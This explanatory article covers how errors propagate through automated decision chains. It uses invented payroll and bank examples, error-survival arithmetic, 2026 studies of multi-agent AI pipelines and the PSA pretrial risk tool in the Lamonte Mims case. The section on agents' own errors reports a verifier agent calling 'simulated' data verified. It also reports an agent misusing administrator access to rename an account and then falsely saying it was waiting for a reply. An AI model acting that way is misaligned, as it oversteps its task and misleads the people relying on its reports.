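# Automated decision chains without human recourse: how an early error becomes a lasting harm

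## What is an automated decision chain, and when does it leave a person without recourse?

An automated decision chain is a sequence in which the output of one automated decision triggers the next. For example, a tax office's computer determines a person's income for the year, and a benefits office's computer uses that figure to calculate an allowance. Or a personnel system marks someone as having left, and the payroll software stops paying them. Organisations build such chains largely to cope with volume. Van Eck remarked in *No Taxation Without Automation* (2019) that taxing a large population without some automated help seems impossible.

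If the first decision rests on wrong data, every later step can work as designed and still do harm, and the person affected may find nobody able to stop it. People have worried about this since at least 1965, when *Analog* published Gordon R. Dickson's short story "Computers Don't Argue". In the story, a man's dispute with a book club over a $4.98 book passes through automated billing, debt collection and small-claims court until a garbled punch card causes him to be recorded as a kidnapper. A court sentences him to death, and the governor's pardon arrives too late because of a routing error.

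An automated decision chain can leave a person without recourse even if it uses no artificial intelligence in the current sense. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* separates three kinds of automation: software that applies rules people wrote beforehand, machine learning that imitates past human judgements, and machine learning that derives new rules by predicting some outcome. A chain can contain any of them. But many common complaints about automation (rigidity, no room for objections, nobody visibly responsible) also apply to software that only follows written rules, and the example below involves only this kind.

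### One wrong digit

In an invented example, Anna's employment contract runs until 31 March 2027, but a clerk types 2026. A program in the personnel system checks every contract's end date each night, and early on 1 April 2026 it sets Anna's record to "expired". Other systems check that field. The login system closes her accounts, the payroll software drops her from the April run, and the door system cancels her badge. The mail server deletes the mailboxes of expired staff after fourteen days and keeps no copy. In a real case, the software developer Ibrahim Diallo lost his job in broadly this way.

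The mistyped year is an input error, meaning a wrong, missing or outdated item of data, or a wrong match, on which the first decision rests. The word "expired" is a status flag: a short label that later systems act on without seeing the evidence behind it. The payroll software never receives Anna's contract, or even the date, only the word. (Where a flag marks a violation or a risk, such as "suspected fraud", and the person has done nothing of the kind, the case is a false positive.)

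That one digit does Anna lasting harm only if four conditions all hold: the input is wrong, the triggers fire automatically, no person checks the process before the harm occurs, and the harm can't be undone afterwards.

If the right year were on file, nothing would happen to Anna. But input errors are hard to eliminate, and the people they affect are badly placed to find them because they typically know only the data they entered themselves. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, list some common errors: an employment status that has since changed, duplicate entries in a credit history, and public records that belong to someone else with the same name. The paper concerns machine learning, but its formal test for wrong data also applies to a simple rule. In this test, *x* is the true facts about a person, *x̃* is the facts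 on file and *d* is the decision rule. If the rule is sound, the person can prove *x*, and *d*(*x*) ≠ *d*(*x̃*), then the decision is wrong by the decision-maker's own standards. Anna's case easily meets the test, because the rule gives "expired" for 2026 and "active" for 2027, and she has a signed contract to prove the right year. But she would first have to learn which date the company holds.

Without the automatic triggers, the personnel system would still write "expired", but no other system would act on it. The record might stay wrong for months, but Anna would go on working, and whoever next went through the list of leavers would have a chance to wonder why she was still at her desk. The triggers make the systems a chain, and the Dutch legal scholar Marlies van Eck includes them in her definition. In *Automated Administrative Chain Decisions & Legal Protection* (2019), she defines an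 automated administrative chain decision as one that comes from a system working without direct human interference, depends on data that other bodies have processed, and influences a further decision by another agency. Her example is child benefit in the Netherlands. If one agency refuses a parent the benefit, the parent also can't get a supplement called the child budget from a different agency, because receiving the benefit is the first condition for the supplement. Software handled 77% of applications for the benefit with no person involved.

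A human checkpoint is a point at which a person must decide whether the chain continues, and has the information, time and authority to stop it. Suppose the personnel system notifies Anna's manager before anything closes, then waits five working days for a decision. This wait is a hold period, a fixed delay between a decision and an irrevocable step that follows from it. The manager knows that Anna has a year of work ahead of her and cancels the flag. A person can take into account a fact that the software has no field for. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an automated assessment for state-provided care with a question about foot problems. The assessor recorded none because the patient was an amputee. The same chapter notes that a borrower can tell a loan officer about a mistake in a credit file, while an online application may offer no place to report it.

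In the final case, the whole chain runs, but the company can reverse it. Anna cannot log in on 1 April and phones the personnel office, where someone corrects the year. The correction goes to every system that acted on the wrong year, and each reverses its own step, a process called correction propagation. Anna loses a morning, but by the afternoon her badge works and she is back on the April payroll.

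If a correction isn't propagated, it may change only the database where it was entered. Van Eck found something close to this in the Dutch agencies. When a Dutch court quashes a decision, the law treats that decision as never having existed. The agency that made it can act on the ruling fairly easily, but the next agency in the chain may avoid revising its own decisions for fear of unforeseen effects in its computer systems. Her qualitative study covers two processes, child benefit and income tax, so it shows how a correction can fail to reach other agencies but not how often this happens.

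### What can be undone, and for whom

A step in the chain can be reversible, compensable or irrevocable. A reversible step can be undone so that the earlier state returns in full, as when the login system closes Anna's account and then reopens it with everything in place. Nobody can undo a compensable step, but someone can partly make up for it. If the April pay run goes out without her, back pay in May covers the sum and perhaps the overdraft charge, but not the weeks of being short of money. Nobody can undo or make up for the main effect of an irrevocable step, as when the mail server erases her mailbox on 15 April.

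Software engineers sort actions in a similar way when they plan how a system should recover from a failure, but they usually think about the state of the system, which can be restored even when the person's situation cannot. Payroll can switch Anna back to "active" in a second, which reverses the step in the database. But if the missing wage made her fall behind on rent and lose her flat, the correction does not give her the flat back. Jail is the clearest example, because a clerk can correct the record and an officer can open the door within the hour, but neither can give back the days already spent inside.

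A step's class can change, depending on what has happened to the person by the time the correction arrives. Back pay on the third day may make up for a missing wage almost completely, but by the sixtieth day the person may have lost their home because they weren't paid.

### Recourse before the harm and after it

Recourse, in the ordinary sense, means that the affected person has a working way to get the error found and its effects stopped or reversed. A complaints address that nobody reads does not meet this definition.

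Some recourse comes before the harm, in the form of a notice, a pause or a chance to answer. American administrative law has long required public agencies to offer some protection of this kind. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) sums up due process as an obligation to give people notice and an opportunity to be heard. Protecting Anna in this way would take very little effort. An email in March reading "your contract ends on 31 March 2026" would have let her spot the wrong year at once. Other recourse comes after the harm and consists of appeal, restoration and compensation. It can be enough when every step is reversible and the correction spreads quickly. When a step is irreversible, only compensation remains, and by definition it does not undo the main loss.

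A company can have a reason to act first and hear the person later. An employee who really has left, perhaps on bad terms, keeps a working login during any hold period, and some companies will reasonably refuse that risk. But the risk is a much stronger reason to disable logins and badges immediately than to stop pay, and it is hardly a reason to delete a mailbox, so a designer can treat these steps differently.

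Recourse after the harm also depends on records. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes American benefits systems that cut people off without explanation, in violation of due process, and lacked the audit trails needed to work out the reason later. Even a fair appeal at one link does not guarantee recourse along the whole chain. Van Eck found that when Dutch citizens objected to a decision, a civil servant reviewed the case in almost every situation, and she judged that this step respected the right of defence. She still concluded that the chain as a whole violated that right, because an objection could not undo all the consequences once other agencies had built on the decision.

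Machine-learning researchers use "recourse" differently. In their papers, "algorithmic recourse" means what a person could change about themselves to get a different result. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) quotes one definition, "an actionable set of changes a person can undertake", and mentions legal recourse separately. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026), a rejected job applicant might learn that one more internship would have brought an interview. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) points out that such advice can stop working when many rejected people follow it and compete for limited places, because the threshold for acceptance can move.

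The larger difference is that this advice assumes the decision is correct. Anna needs something closer to what the same researchers call contestability. Freiesleben and colleagues describe it as starting from the presumption that a decision may be wrong and looking for evidence to overturn it. Huang and Grote add that the relationship is then adversarial, since an organisation may prefer that nobody find its mistake. Telling Anna that she would still have a login if her contract ended a year later makes no sense as advice, because it does end a year later than recorded. In a system with a single rule, that explanation would at least reveal the wrong date. With a model that weighs dozens of items, the explanation might name any of them, and Huang and Grote judge such explanations an inefficient tool for detecting errors in data.

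Even contestability falls short of recourse in the ordinary sense. Huang and Grote define it as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. Anna could have that information, win her argument with the personnel office, and still be locked out of the building because the door system never received the correction.

### A chain, a single error, and a person in name only

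When a bank's computer wrongly refuses a loan and no further decisions follow, the same decision is both the error and the cause of the harm, and the bank can correct it. In a chain, the error is often in an earlier decision than the one that causes the harm. When Anna calls payroll about her missing wage, payroll correctly finds that her status is listed as "expired" and that the software does not pay people with that status.

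This has happened with Dutch wage tax. Van Eck explains that when employees file no return, the tax administration sets an official income figure without their involvement and records it in a national database. The employee receives no formal decision, and so has nothing to challenge, until another agency uses the figure in a decision of its own.

Inspecting the software that made the decision may not help either. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) treat automated decision-making as a process that involves both people and machines, starts before the decision and includes its effects. They note that problems often originate outside the model. An audit of Anna's date-checking program, for example, would find no fault in it.

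Anna's chain was fully automated once the clerk finished typing. Many chains include a person, but that person is a real check only if they can stop a wrong decision. Suppose the company appoints a supervisor who receives a monthly list of 400 expired contracts and a button marked "confirm all". The supervisor now approves every closure, but has no contracts to look at and perhaps ten minutes for the job, so Anna is no better off. Automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes effective review even less likely. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, writing for Jotwell in 2022, warned that because of this bias, sorting by largely invisible systems earlier in a process may deprive people of real human judgement at the end.

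*Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021), the paper Hildebrandt was reviewing, points out that an organisation can have adequate human input overall while some of its cases get none. So even if an organisation's staff generally review decisions, they may not have reviewed Anna's.

Organisations also have a reason to stress the human part in a decision. Between 2015 and 2020, the British Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, which affected how closely officers examined their applications. When campaigners challenged the tool, the Home Office answered that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, uses the case to argue that automated systems can violate people's rights without formally deciding anything. When she wrote, the tool's full details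 were still unknown, including to the people it had sorted.

Huang and Grote observe that an official can misuse a sound recommendation or make up for a bad one. So when an official has real discretion, anyone who wants to challenge the result has to find out both what the computer showed the official and what the official did with it.

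## How does one wrong input turn into many wrong actions?

Anna's contract date was wrong, and anyone with the contract could have seen it. Many chains begin with something less clear-cut, such as a probable match between two records, which later steps treat as certain. The process has six stages: an error enters; a threshold turns doubtful evidence into a definite status flag; other systems receive the flag without its source; each system follows its own rule correctly; the resulting actions look like new evidence; and a later correction reaches the first record but not the copies.

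### From a probable match to a bad credit file

In another invented example, a bank compares its customers every night with a purchased list of people who have passed bad cheques. The list includes a Ruth Cole born on 4 March 1988. One of the bank's customers is a Ruth Cole born on 14 March 1988, who has never passed a bad cheque. The matching program compares names and birth dates and gives the pair a similarity score of 0.83 out of 1. The error has now entered, but anyone who saw the score and the two dates would still have reason to doubt the match. (All the software in this example follows rules that people wrote, and no person takes part until Ruth complains.)

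Ruth's score of 0.83 is above the bank's threshold of 0.80, so the program writes "fraud match" in her record. It would have written the same for a score of 0.99 and nothing for 0.79. A score of 0.83 also doesn't mean that the match is 83% likely to be right. Suppose that 100 of the bank's 10,000 customers are on the list, and the program flags 80 of them along with 4% of the other 9,900, or 396 people. Then only 80 of the 476 flags, or about 17%, are correct. The bank needs a threshold because a card either works or it doesn't, but it could have sent the score along with the flag.

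Only the words "fraud match" and a date go out overnight to the card system, the payments system and a database that several lenders share. The score, the birth dates and the name of the list stay in the matching program. A loan officer at another lender who looked Ruth up couldn't see that the two birth dates are ten days apart.

Each system then does what its designers intended. The card system blocks her card. The payments system stops her standing orders, including the rent. Another lender's software turns down her application for a car loan.

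Ruth's rent doesn't arrive, so her landlord's software reports a missed payment to a credit bureau. A month later the bank's software reviews her account and finds a fraud flag, a missed payment and a refused loan. These look like three separate reasons to distrust her, but one mistaken match produced all of them.

The odds that a random customer is on the list are 1 to 99. The program flags 80% of the people on the list and 4% of everyone else, so a flag multiplies those odds by 20, which gives the 17% above. Suppose that people on the list miss rent payments five times as often as other customers. A reviewer who treated the missed rent as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 5 again and conclude that Ruth is about 50% likely to be the woman on the list. But the bank caused the missed rent by stopping the payment, and would have done so whichever Ruth Cole she was. The missed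 rent is therefore not evidence of who she is, so the correct multiplier is 1 and the probability stays at 17%.

In the second month Ruth reaches someone at the bank, shows her passport, and has the flag removed from her record there, but the lenders' shared database still has its copy. If the bank imports that database every week, the flag may come back. The credit bureau's entry is harder to remove because the rent did arrive late. So a correction has to propagate even to entries that other systems recorded accurately.

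### How many errors survive the chain

Some of the later steps may catch the error. Write *d*ᵢ for the share of errors that step *i* catches out of those that reach it. A share of 1 − *d*ᵢ gets past, and if the steps catch errors independently of one another, the share that survives all *n* steps is

(1 − *d*₁) × (1 − *d*₂) × … × (1 − *d*ₙ)

If 5,000 of 1,000,000 records (0.5%) are wrong, and each of five steps in a chain catches 20% of the errors that reach it, about 1,638 errors (0.8⁵, or 32.8%) reach the end. This protection depends on the checks being independent. If every step consults the same wrong record, the flag and the record always agree, so all 5,000 errors get through. A single check at the source that catches 90% of errors leaves 500, and it would take eleven independent 20% checks to do better.

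Counting only the errors that reach the end of the chain understates the harm, because if an error is caught at the fourth step, the first three steps have already acted on it.

| Arrangement | Errors that reach the end | Wrong actions along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent checks, each catching 20% | 1,638 | 13,446 |
| Five steps that all consult the same wrong record | 5,000 | 25,000 |
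| One check at the source catching 90%, none after it | 500 | 2,500 |

The right-hand column assumes that each step acts on every error it misses, and that catching an error later doesn't undo the earlier actions.

Checks can also fail together without sharing a record, because some errors are harder to detect than others. Suppose half of the 5,000 errors are obvious and the other half look normal. Each step catches 40% of the obvious errors that reach it and none of the others. The first step still catches 20% of all errors, but 2,694 errors now reach the end instead of 1,638, because most of the errors that reach the later steps are the ones that look normal.

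Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested the product formula on a chain of four AI agents, programs in which a language model does part of a task and passes on the result. The agents produced financial analyses. The first extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third turned these into prose, and the fourth reviewed the prose without seeing the filings. After the first agent finished, the researchers altered 346 figures, typically by 15 to 40%. Simple number-matching programs between the agents caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors. From these rates, the formula predicted that 10.6% of the errors (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893) would survive, but 16.2% did.

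Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to figures that the checks missed because an agent had rounded or reformatted them. Judging by their other numbers, the formula seems to have come this close partly by luck. The three checks together flagged 76.9% of the errors, hardly more than the first check alone, because the later checks mostly caught the same figures again. Independent checks with the same catch rates would have flagged 89.4%. Fewer errors survived than this overlap would imply because wrong figures also disappear without any check. In a chain with no checks, 39.3% of them were gone from the final report, presumably because the agents left out or recalculated figures as they rewrote the text.

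In the same paper, two language models checked the first agent's output for suspicious figures, again without the filings. One missed 95 of the 346 errors and the other missed 84. Both missed the same 45 errors, compared with about 23 expected if their misses had been independent. Neither model had anything to compare the figures with, so both could miss a wrong dollar amount of a believable size.

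Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, came close to testing what happens when every step consults the same wrong record. They gave teams of AI agents questions whose answers require facts from several documents, then planted an error either in the input the whole team shared or in one agent's input. Averaged over six ways of organising the team, the shared error lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while the error at a single agent lowered it by only about 2 to 4. Adding more agents therefore offers little protection if they all start from the same mistake.

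The position of a check also matters. When Singh and Pawar ran their number-matching program only after the last agent, 58.4% of the errors survived, against 60.7% with no check at all. The comparison puts the final check at a slight disadvantage, since no later agent could act on what it found. But regardless of this set-up, errors also get harder to spot as they move along the chain. GPT-4o, reading the text without the filings, spotted 72.0% of the wrong figures in the first agent's output and 50.9% in the final version. In the paper's example, a cost of $63.1 billion becomes $71.2 billion, then a year-on-year increase of 8.3%, and then a remark about supply chain disruptions. A reader can't check that remark against a single line in a filing. Likewise, someone who finds only "missed payment" in Ruth's credit file has no reason to compare two birth dates.

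### The race against time

An error that gets past every check does less harm if someone discovers it before the irrevocable step. Suppose that discovery takes 21 days on average and that the times follow an exponential distribution. This means that an undiscovered error has the same chance of coming to light on any given day, however long it has already lasted. The share discovered within *t* days is then

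1 − exp(−*t*/21)

which comes to 9% at 2 days, 49% at 14 days and 76% at 30 days. Anna's company deletes the mailboxes of expired staff after 14 days. If it discovered wrong expiries at this rate, it would destroy slightly more than half of the wrongly expired mailboxes before anyone noticed. And of the 1,638 errors that survived the five independent checks, about 841 would still be undiscovered after 14 days. A longer hold period improves these odds, at the price of delaying the flags that are right.

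The 21-day average is only an illustration, and a constant daily chance of discovery is often unrealistic, because people tend to discover errors when something stops working. Suppose half of the errors lock somebody out and take 2 days on average to discover, while the other half have no obvious effect and take 40. The average is still 21 days, but the share discovered within 2 days rises from 9% to 34%, and the share within 14 days from 49% to 65%. The average discovery time is therefore a poor guide to how many errors will be discovered before a short deadline, unless one also knows how the times are spread.

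But if the first thing the person notices is the irreversible step, as when someone opens a folder and finds the files gone, the average is irrelevant because nobody discovers the error beforehand.

The formula also leaves out the time between discovering an error and correcting it. Ruth knew something was wrong the day her card failed, but she didn't reach someone who could act until the second month. If a correction takes five days after discovery, a 14-day wait leaves only nine days to discover the error. The share of errors corrected in time then falls from 49% to 35%, and with a two-day wait it falls to zero.

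### Planted errors in chains of AI agents

In 2026, several groups of researchers fed errors to AI agents and watched what followed, which they could not reasonably do with people's bank records.

In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a single Claude model solve arithmetic problems in pipelines of three to seven stages, where later stages used earlier results. They introduced one fault near the start and counted how many later stages were wrong. Across 750 runs, faults that produced no error message corrupted an average of 0.93 later stages in the three-stage pipeline, 2.80 in the five-stage one and 4.67 in the seven-stage one. They acknowledge that this growth partly follows from the design, because a stage that multiplies an earlier wrong result will also produce a wrong result.

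How often the model recovered depended on the kind of fault. In a separate set of 150 runs, it always recovered when a calculation tool failed, by doing the calculation itself. When an instruction was ambiguous, it worked out the intended operation and reached the right answer in 30% of runs. It never recovered from misleading information in its context, conflicting results or an action taken too early. Retrying didn't help in these cases because the fault was still there. The order of faults by recovery rate was much the same with two other Claude models. It also held when the researchers presented the same calculations as a loan application passing from an intake officer to a risk analyst, a compliance officer and an approval manager, although the recovery rate for tool failures fell to 70%.

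A model can recover from a failed tool because the tool returns an error message and the model still has the correct inputs to redo the calculation, but it can carry a wrong number through to the end because the number looks just like a right one. In a further test, the researchers gave the model a trusted value from the previous stage and permission to correct anything that didn't fit, and it recovered from 67% of the hidden faults. With permission but no trusted value, it recovered from 8%, about the same as with neither. The model could repair an error when it had something reliable to compare it with, but it rarely found one unaided.

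Similarly, if the personnel system sent Anna's payroll software a garbled file, the pay run would probably stop and someone would take a look. But "expired" is a valid entry, so the run goes ahead.

Even an agent that has the right evidence can adopt another agent's error. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, gave AI agents all the material they needed to answer a question, confirmed that they could answer it, and then added a message from another agent. Across 25 combinations of model and task, agents that saw the message got 297 of 2,667 of these questions wrong, or 11.1%. In the worst combination, they got 32% wrong. In 77 of the 82 cases that the researchers audited, the agent had adopted the specific wrong answer in the message. Presenting the message as unverified tool output made no measurable difference on the task with enough cases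 to tell, and explicitly instructing agents to put the evidence first didn't help either.

In some of these tests, the researchers changed only a message's conclusion and left its reasoning unchanged. This changed the answers significantly in four of nine comparisons. These tests are about as close as the experiments come to a status flag, which is a conclusion without reasoning. The result suggests that sending the evidence along with a flag won't always protect against a wrong flag.

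Stopping agents from passing messages on would not help either. Gong and colleagues found that correct messages fixed about as many answers as wrong messages spoiled, and that removing correct messages lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A general warning to be careful helped only slightly. Telling the agent exactly where the error was worked best, but that requires someone to have already found the error.

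### Errors that agents made themselves

*AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measured how often an agent's own mistakes spread, which experiments with planted errors can't do. It examined 450 test cases from customer service, data analysis and document processing, using the same tools and instructions as systems in commercial use. Of the 847 steps that failed, the researchers traced 312 failures to the step itself and 535, or 63.2%, to an earlier failed step, so each original failure led to about 1.7 others on average. A run of inherited failures lasted 2.1 steps on average. Runs that started with lost context lasted 3.2 steps and those that started with a tool failure lasted 1.4, which fits the pattern in the Claude experiment.

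The 63.2% may be too high. The researchers counted a failed step as inherited whenever a step that fed directly into it had also failed, even if the later step would have failed anyway. They tested this rule on 30 failing cases by replacing the supposed original failure with a correct result, and the later steps improved in 26 of them. But a language model did the scoring throughout, and such judges make mistakes. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scored an experiment in which three agents planned a trip, and found that the automated judge had counted agents' reports of another agent's error as new errors. This kind of mistake makes errors seem to spread more than they do.

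Longer tasks give errors more time to spread. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on data analyses of about 33 requests each, in which later requests build on earlier results. Accuracy fell by almost 47 percentage points between the first tenth of a task and the last. Later requests also tend to be harder, so inherited errors can't account for the whole drop. But in the most common type of failure caused by task length, the agent correctly carried out a step using wrong earlier results, as the card system did with Ruth's flag. The agents also took fewer steps per request as they went on, which the researchers think made early mistakes harder to catch.

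One attempted remedy was to wipe the agent's working environment partway through a run, so that it had to rebuild its results from the conversation. This slightly helped runs that were going badly but considerably harmed those that were going well, because it erased good results along with bad ones.

In a November 2026 study, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the original error. The error typically entered 18% of the way through a run, and agents then reused the wrong information a median of five times (range two to eight) before the error showed. In 68 of the runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the failure. In 60 of those, an agent had the contrary evidence in its input and either never mentioned it or acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify results noted that some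 distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified.

An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and 34 runs contained a response, usually a retry or a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the wrong information. When agents made a new plan, they typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

Even correcting the belief might not undo its effects. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company whose task was to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was located. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restarting the agent would clear its mistaken belief, but the account would still have the wrong name.

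The study has two limitations. A Claude model classified the logs, and the researchers have no human check of its consistency. However, in 59% of the runs where a comparison was possible, the model placed the original error within one step of the point that human annotators had marked as decisive. Every run in the sample had also failed, so the study can't show how often agents notice an error, fix it and go on to succeed, which would be the most useful thing to know about *d*ᵢ.

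### From laboratory tasks to people

These percentages don't apply to bail, payroll or benefits. The tasks were sums, quiz questions and reports, researchers planted the errors in most of the experiments, and the models were older than the best ones now available. The results also don't measure what share of personnel or court records is wrong. They include few irrevocable steps. In 92 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, no action touched a shared or outside system.

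The patterns are more likely to carry over, though the experiments may underestimate how often errors get through. A language model that receives a doubtful message can weigh it against other evidence, and in Gong and colleagues' tests it kept its correct answer almost nine times out of ten. Software with the rule "if expired, do not pay" can't question the flag it receives, so every wrong flag gets through unless a person or a separate check steps in.

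In another respect, the agent experiments may be too pessimistic, because none of them includes an affected person who knows the truth and wants the error fixed. Ruth noticed her blocked card within a day and had every reason to pursue the matter. Someone in her position could be a far better check than any the researchers tested, provided that person learns of the error in time and reaches someone able to act on it.

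Many decisions about people also can't be checked against a known correct answer. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that AI agents do well at programming partly because a computer can test the result and errors surface quickly. In law, by contrast, a qualified practitioner has to assess the output. Establishing that a "high risk" label was wrong is much harder than establishing which Ruth Cole passed the bad cheques, so errors in such labels may last far longer than a formula based on discovery times would predict.

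Reid and colleagues also stress that an organisation that runs every agent in a system can change any of them, but loses that control once its agents deal with those of other organisations. One research team could inspect and alter every step of the chain in the experiments. Ruth's bank can delete its own flag in a minute, but it has no access to the credit bureau's file, where the missed payment will stay until the bureau agrees to remove it.

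## How can a data error wrongly free or jail someone before trial?

After an arrest, a court has to decide quickly whether the person waits for trial at home or in jail. It relies heavily on records that other people made: the charge a police officer gave when bringing the person to jail, convictions other courts entered years ago and, in many American counties, a risk score that combines the two. A mistake in these records can free someone the court's guidelines would have held, or keep someone in a cell after a judge has ordered their release.

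### From a criminal record to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points-based tool that estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or face a new arrest before trial. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, an American philanthropy now called Arnold Ventures, developed it using a statistical analysis of 750,000 past cases to set the weights. The software only adds up points and doesn't change as it processes new cases.

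A staff member looks up nine facts about the person, such as age, pending charges and earlier convictions, and the software turns them into three results. Two are scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The third is a flag that warns of a new violent arrest. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) sets out the weights. Seven of the nine facts count towards the new-arrest score:

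| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | 2 |

The software then converts the total to the six-point scale. A total of 0 becomes a score of 1, totals of 1 and 2 become 2, 3 and 4 become 3, 5 and 6 become 4, 7 and 8 become 5, and anything from 9 to the maximum of 13 becomes 6.

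Suppose the police arrest a 21-year-old who has another case pending and one felony conviction, for which he spent three months in jail. He should get 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending case, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the jail sentence. The total of 8 converts to a score of 5. If the staff member overlooks the jail sentence, the total is 6 and the score is 4. The staff member could also record a jail sentence for someone who never had one. Either mistake changes the score by exactly one, unless the other answers already total 9 or more, when it has no effect. The score for missing court and the violence flag don't use the jail sentence, so the mistake wouldn't change them.

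APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), from a project that helps courts use the tool, needs a long list of rules just to settle whether someone has been to jail. A sentence counts only if it was for 14 days or more, so several ten-day sentences don't count, even if the judge imposed them on the same date. A 20-day sentence counts even if the person got out after ten days, but a suspended two-year sentence doesn't. A staff member has to work this out from an abbreviated criminal record, sometimes from another county or state, and then enter yes or no. That entry doesn't show any doubt about the answer, just as the label "fraud match" didn't show that the score at Ruth's bank was only 0.83.

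APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibit calculating the scores by hand, "to avoid human error". This rule prevents arithmetic mistakes, but not errors caused by an answer that is already wrong when a staff member enters it. The requirements also call for continuing quality checks and a report that shows all nine answers, so a lawyer who knows the client's history could spot a wrong one.

The arrested person can't correct the score directly, because the manual bars staff from using anything the person tells them. Someone who missed a court date while in hospital still gets the points for missing it, although staff can mention the hospital stay to the judge. The rule presumably exists because people have a motive to talk their scores down, but it also excludes the account of the one person who certainly knows where they were that day.

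Each place sets its own policy for turning scores into a recommendation. *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool* (Lum, Boudin and Price, 2020) describes San Francisco's four-step version. After calculating the scores, staff check the current charge against a list of serious offences such as murder and robbery. A charge on the list leads straight to "Release Not Recommended", as does a violent charge combined with a violence flag. For everyone else, staff look up the two scores in a grid, which gives one of four recommendations. The mildest is release with reminders of court dates, and the strictest is "Release Not Recommended". A second list of charges can then make the recommendation one level stricter. The judge sees the resulting recommendation before making the decision.

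### The release of Lamonte Mims

On 4 July 2017, San Francisco police arrested Lamonte Mims, who was 19, for possessing a gun. He was on probation for a felony and had already spent three months in jail. A non-profit organisation, the San Francisco Pretrial Diversion Project, filled in his PSA for the sheriff's office. According to ABC7 News, the form recorded "no" for the ninth question, on earlier jail sentences, when the answer should have been yes. The project's head, Nancy Rubin, told NPR that someone on her staff had miscalculated the number of days Mims had spent in jail, in a story that appeared as KPBS's *Did A Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute To This San Francisco Man's Murder?*

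KTVU's *Twin Peaks killing raises questions on computer program that evaluates inmates* reports that Mims scored six and should have had two more points. The six was probably his total before conversion, since the final scale stops at six and has no room for two more points. If so, his new-arrest score was 4 when it should have been 5, and that one-point difference changed the recommendation under San Francisco's grid. Mims qualified for release under "assertive case management", the closest supervision available, but the correct score would have led to a recommendation against release.

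On 11 July Mims came before Judge Sharon Reardon. Judges in San Francisco receive the charges and the criminal record along with the score, so the evidence of the earlier sentence should have been in the same packet. According to a transcript obtained by KTVU, the judge asked the prosecutor for his position on custody, and he answered that he had reviewed the assessment: "It appears to take into consideration all of the materials in my file." He asked only that Mims report at least four times a week at first. The judge followed the recommendation and released Mims.

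Five days later, two people robbed Edward French, a 71-year-old film location scout, of his camera at the Twin Peaks viewpoint, and one of them shot him dead. Prosecutors charged Mims and 20-year-old Fantasy Decuir. Seven years later, a jury convicted both of first-degree murder, and they were sentenced to life without parole (San Francisco District Attorney, *Fantasy Decuir and Lamonte Mims Sentenced to Life*). Trial evidence showed that Decuir fired the shot.

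People were involved at several points in this chain. A person entered the wrong answer, a prosecutor with access to the file reviewed the result, and a judge who could have stopped the release approved it. But the prosecutor apparently took the score as a fair summary of the file, and the judge heard no objection to it. Their reviews added little protection because both relied on the form when they could have checked it.

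The right answer might not have kept Mims in jail. Rubin's organisation wrote to the judges afterwards that a correct assessment would not have recommended release, but San Francisco's judges didn't always follow such recommendations. Skog and Lacoe (2021), in *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*, found that when the recommendation was against release, judges still released the person in 27% of cases. If that rate had applied to Mims, he would still have had roughly a one in four chance of going free on 11 July, though the gun charge could have made his own chance lower.

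### How much the score counts

Critics of the PSA took the case as proof that judges defer to it, a form of automation bias. Eric Siddall, a Los Angeles prosecutor, told NPR that judges find it very hard to go against a tool "couched in science" because they don't want to look capricious or be overturned by a higher court. Skog and Lacoe's figures only partly support this. Judges departed from the recommendation fairly often, in both directions. When it was to release, for example, they had not done so by the first hearing in 30% of cases. The figures can't show how often judges who agreed with the recommendation would have made the same decision without it.

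Other critics objected to the formula. Tony Ribera, a former San Francisco police chief, complained that three violent offences count the same as ten, and KTVU pointed out that the score ignores probation. Both objections would apply even if every answer on the form were correct. Civil rights groups also attacked the tool, but on opposite grounds. Upturn's *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information* cite a joint statement by a broad coalition, which argued that courts shouldn't use such instruments at all and should put their limited resources into a stronger presumption of release and meaningful hearings for everyone.

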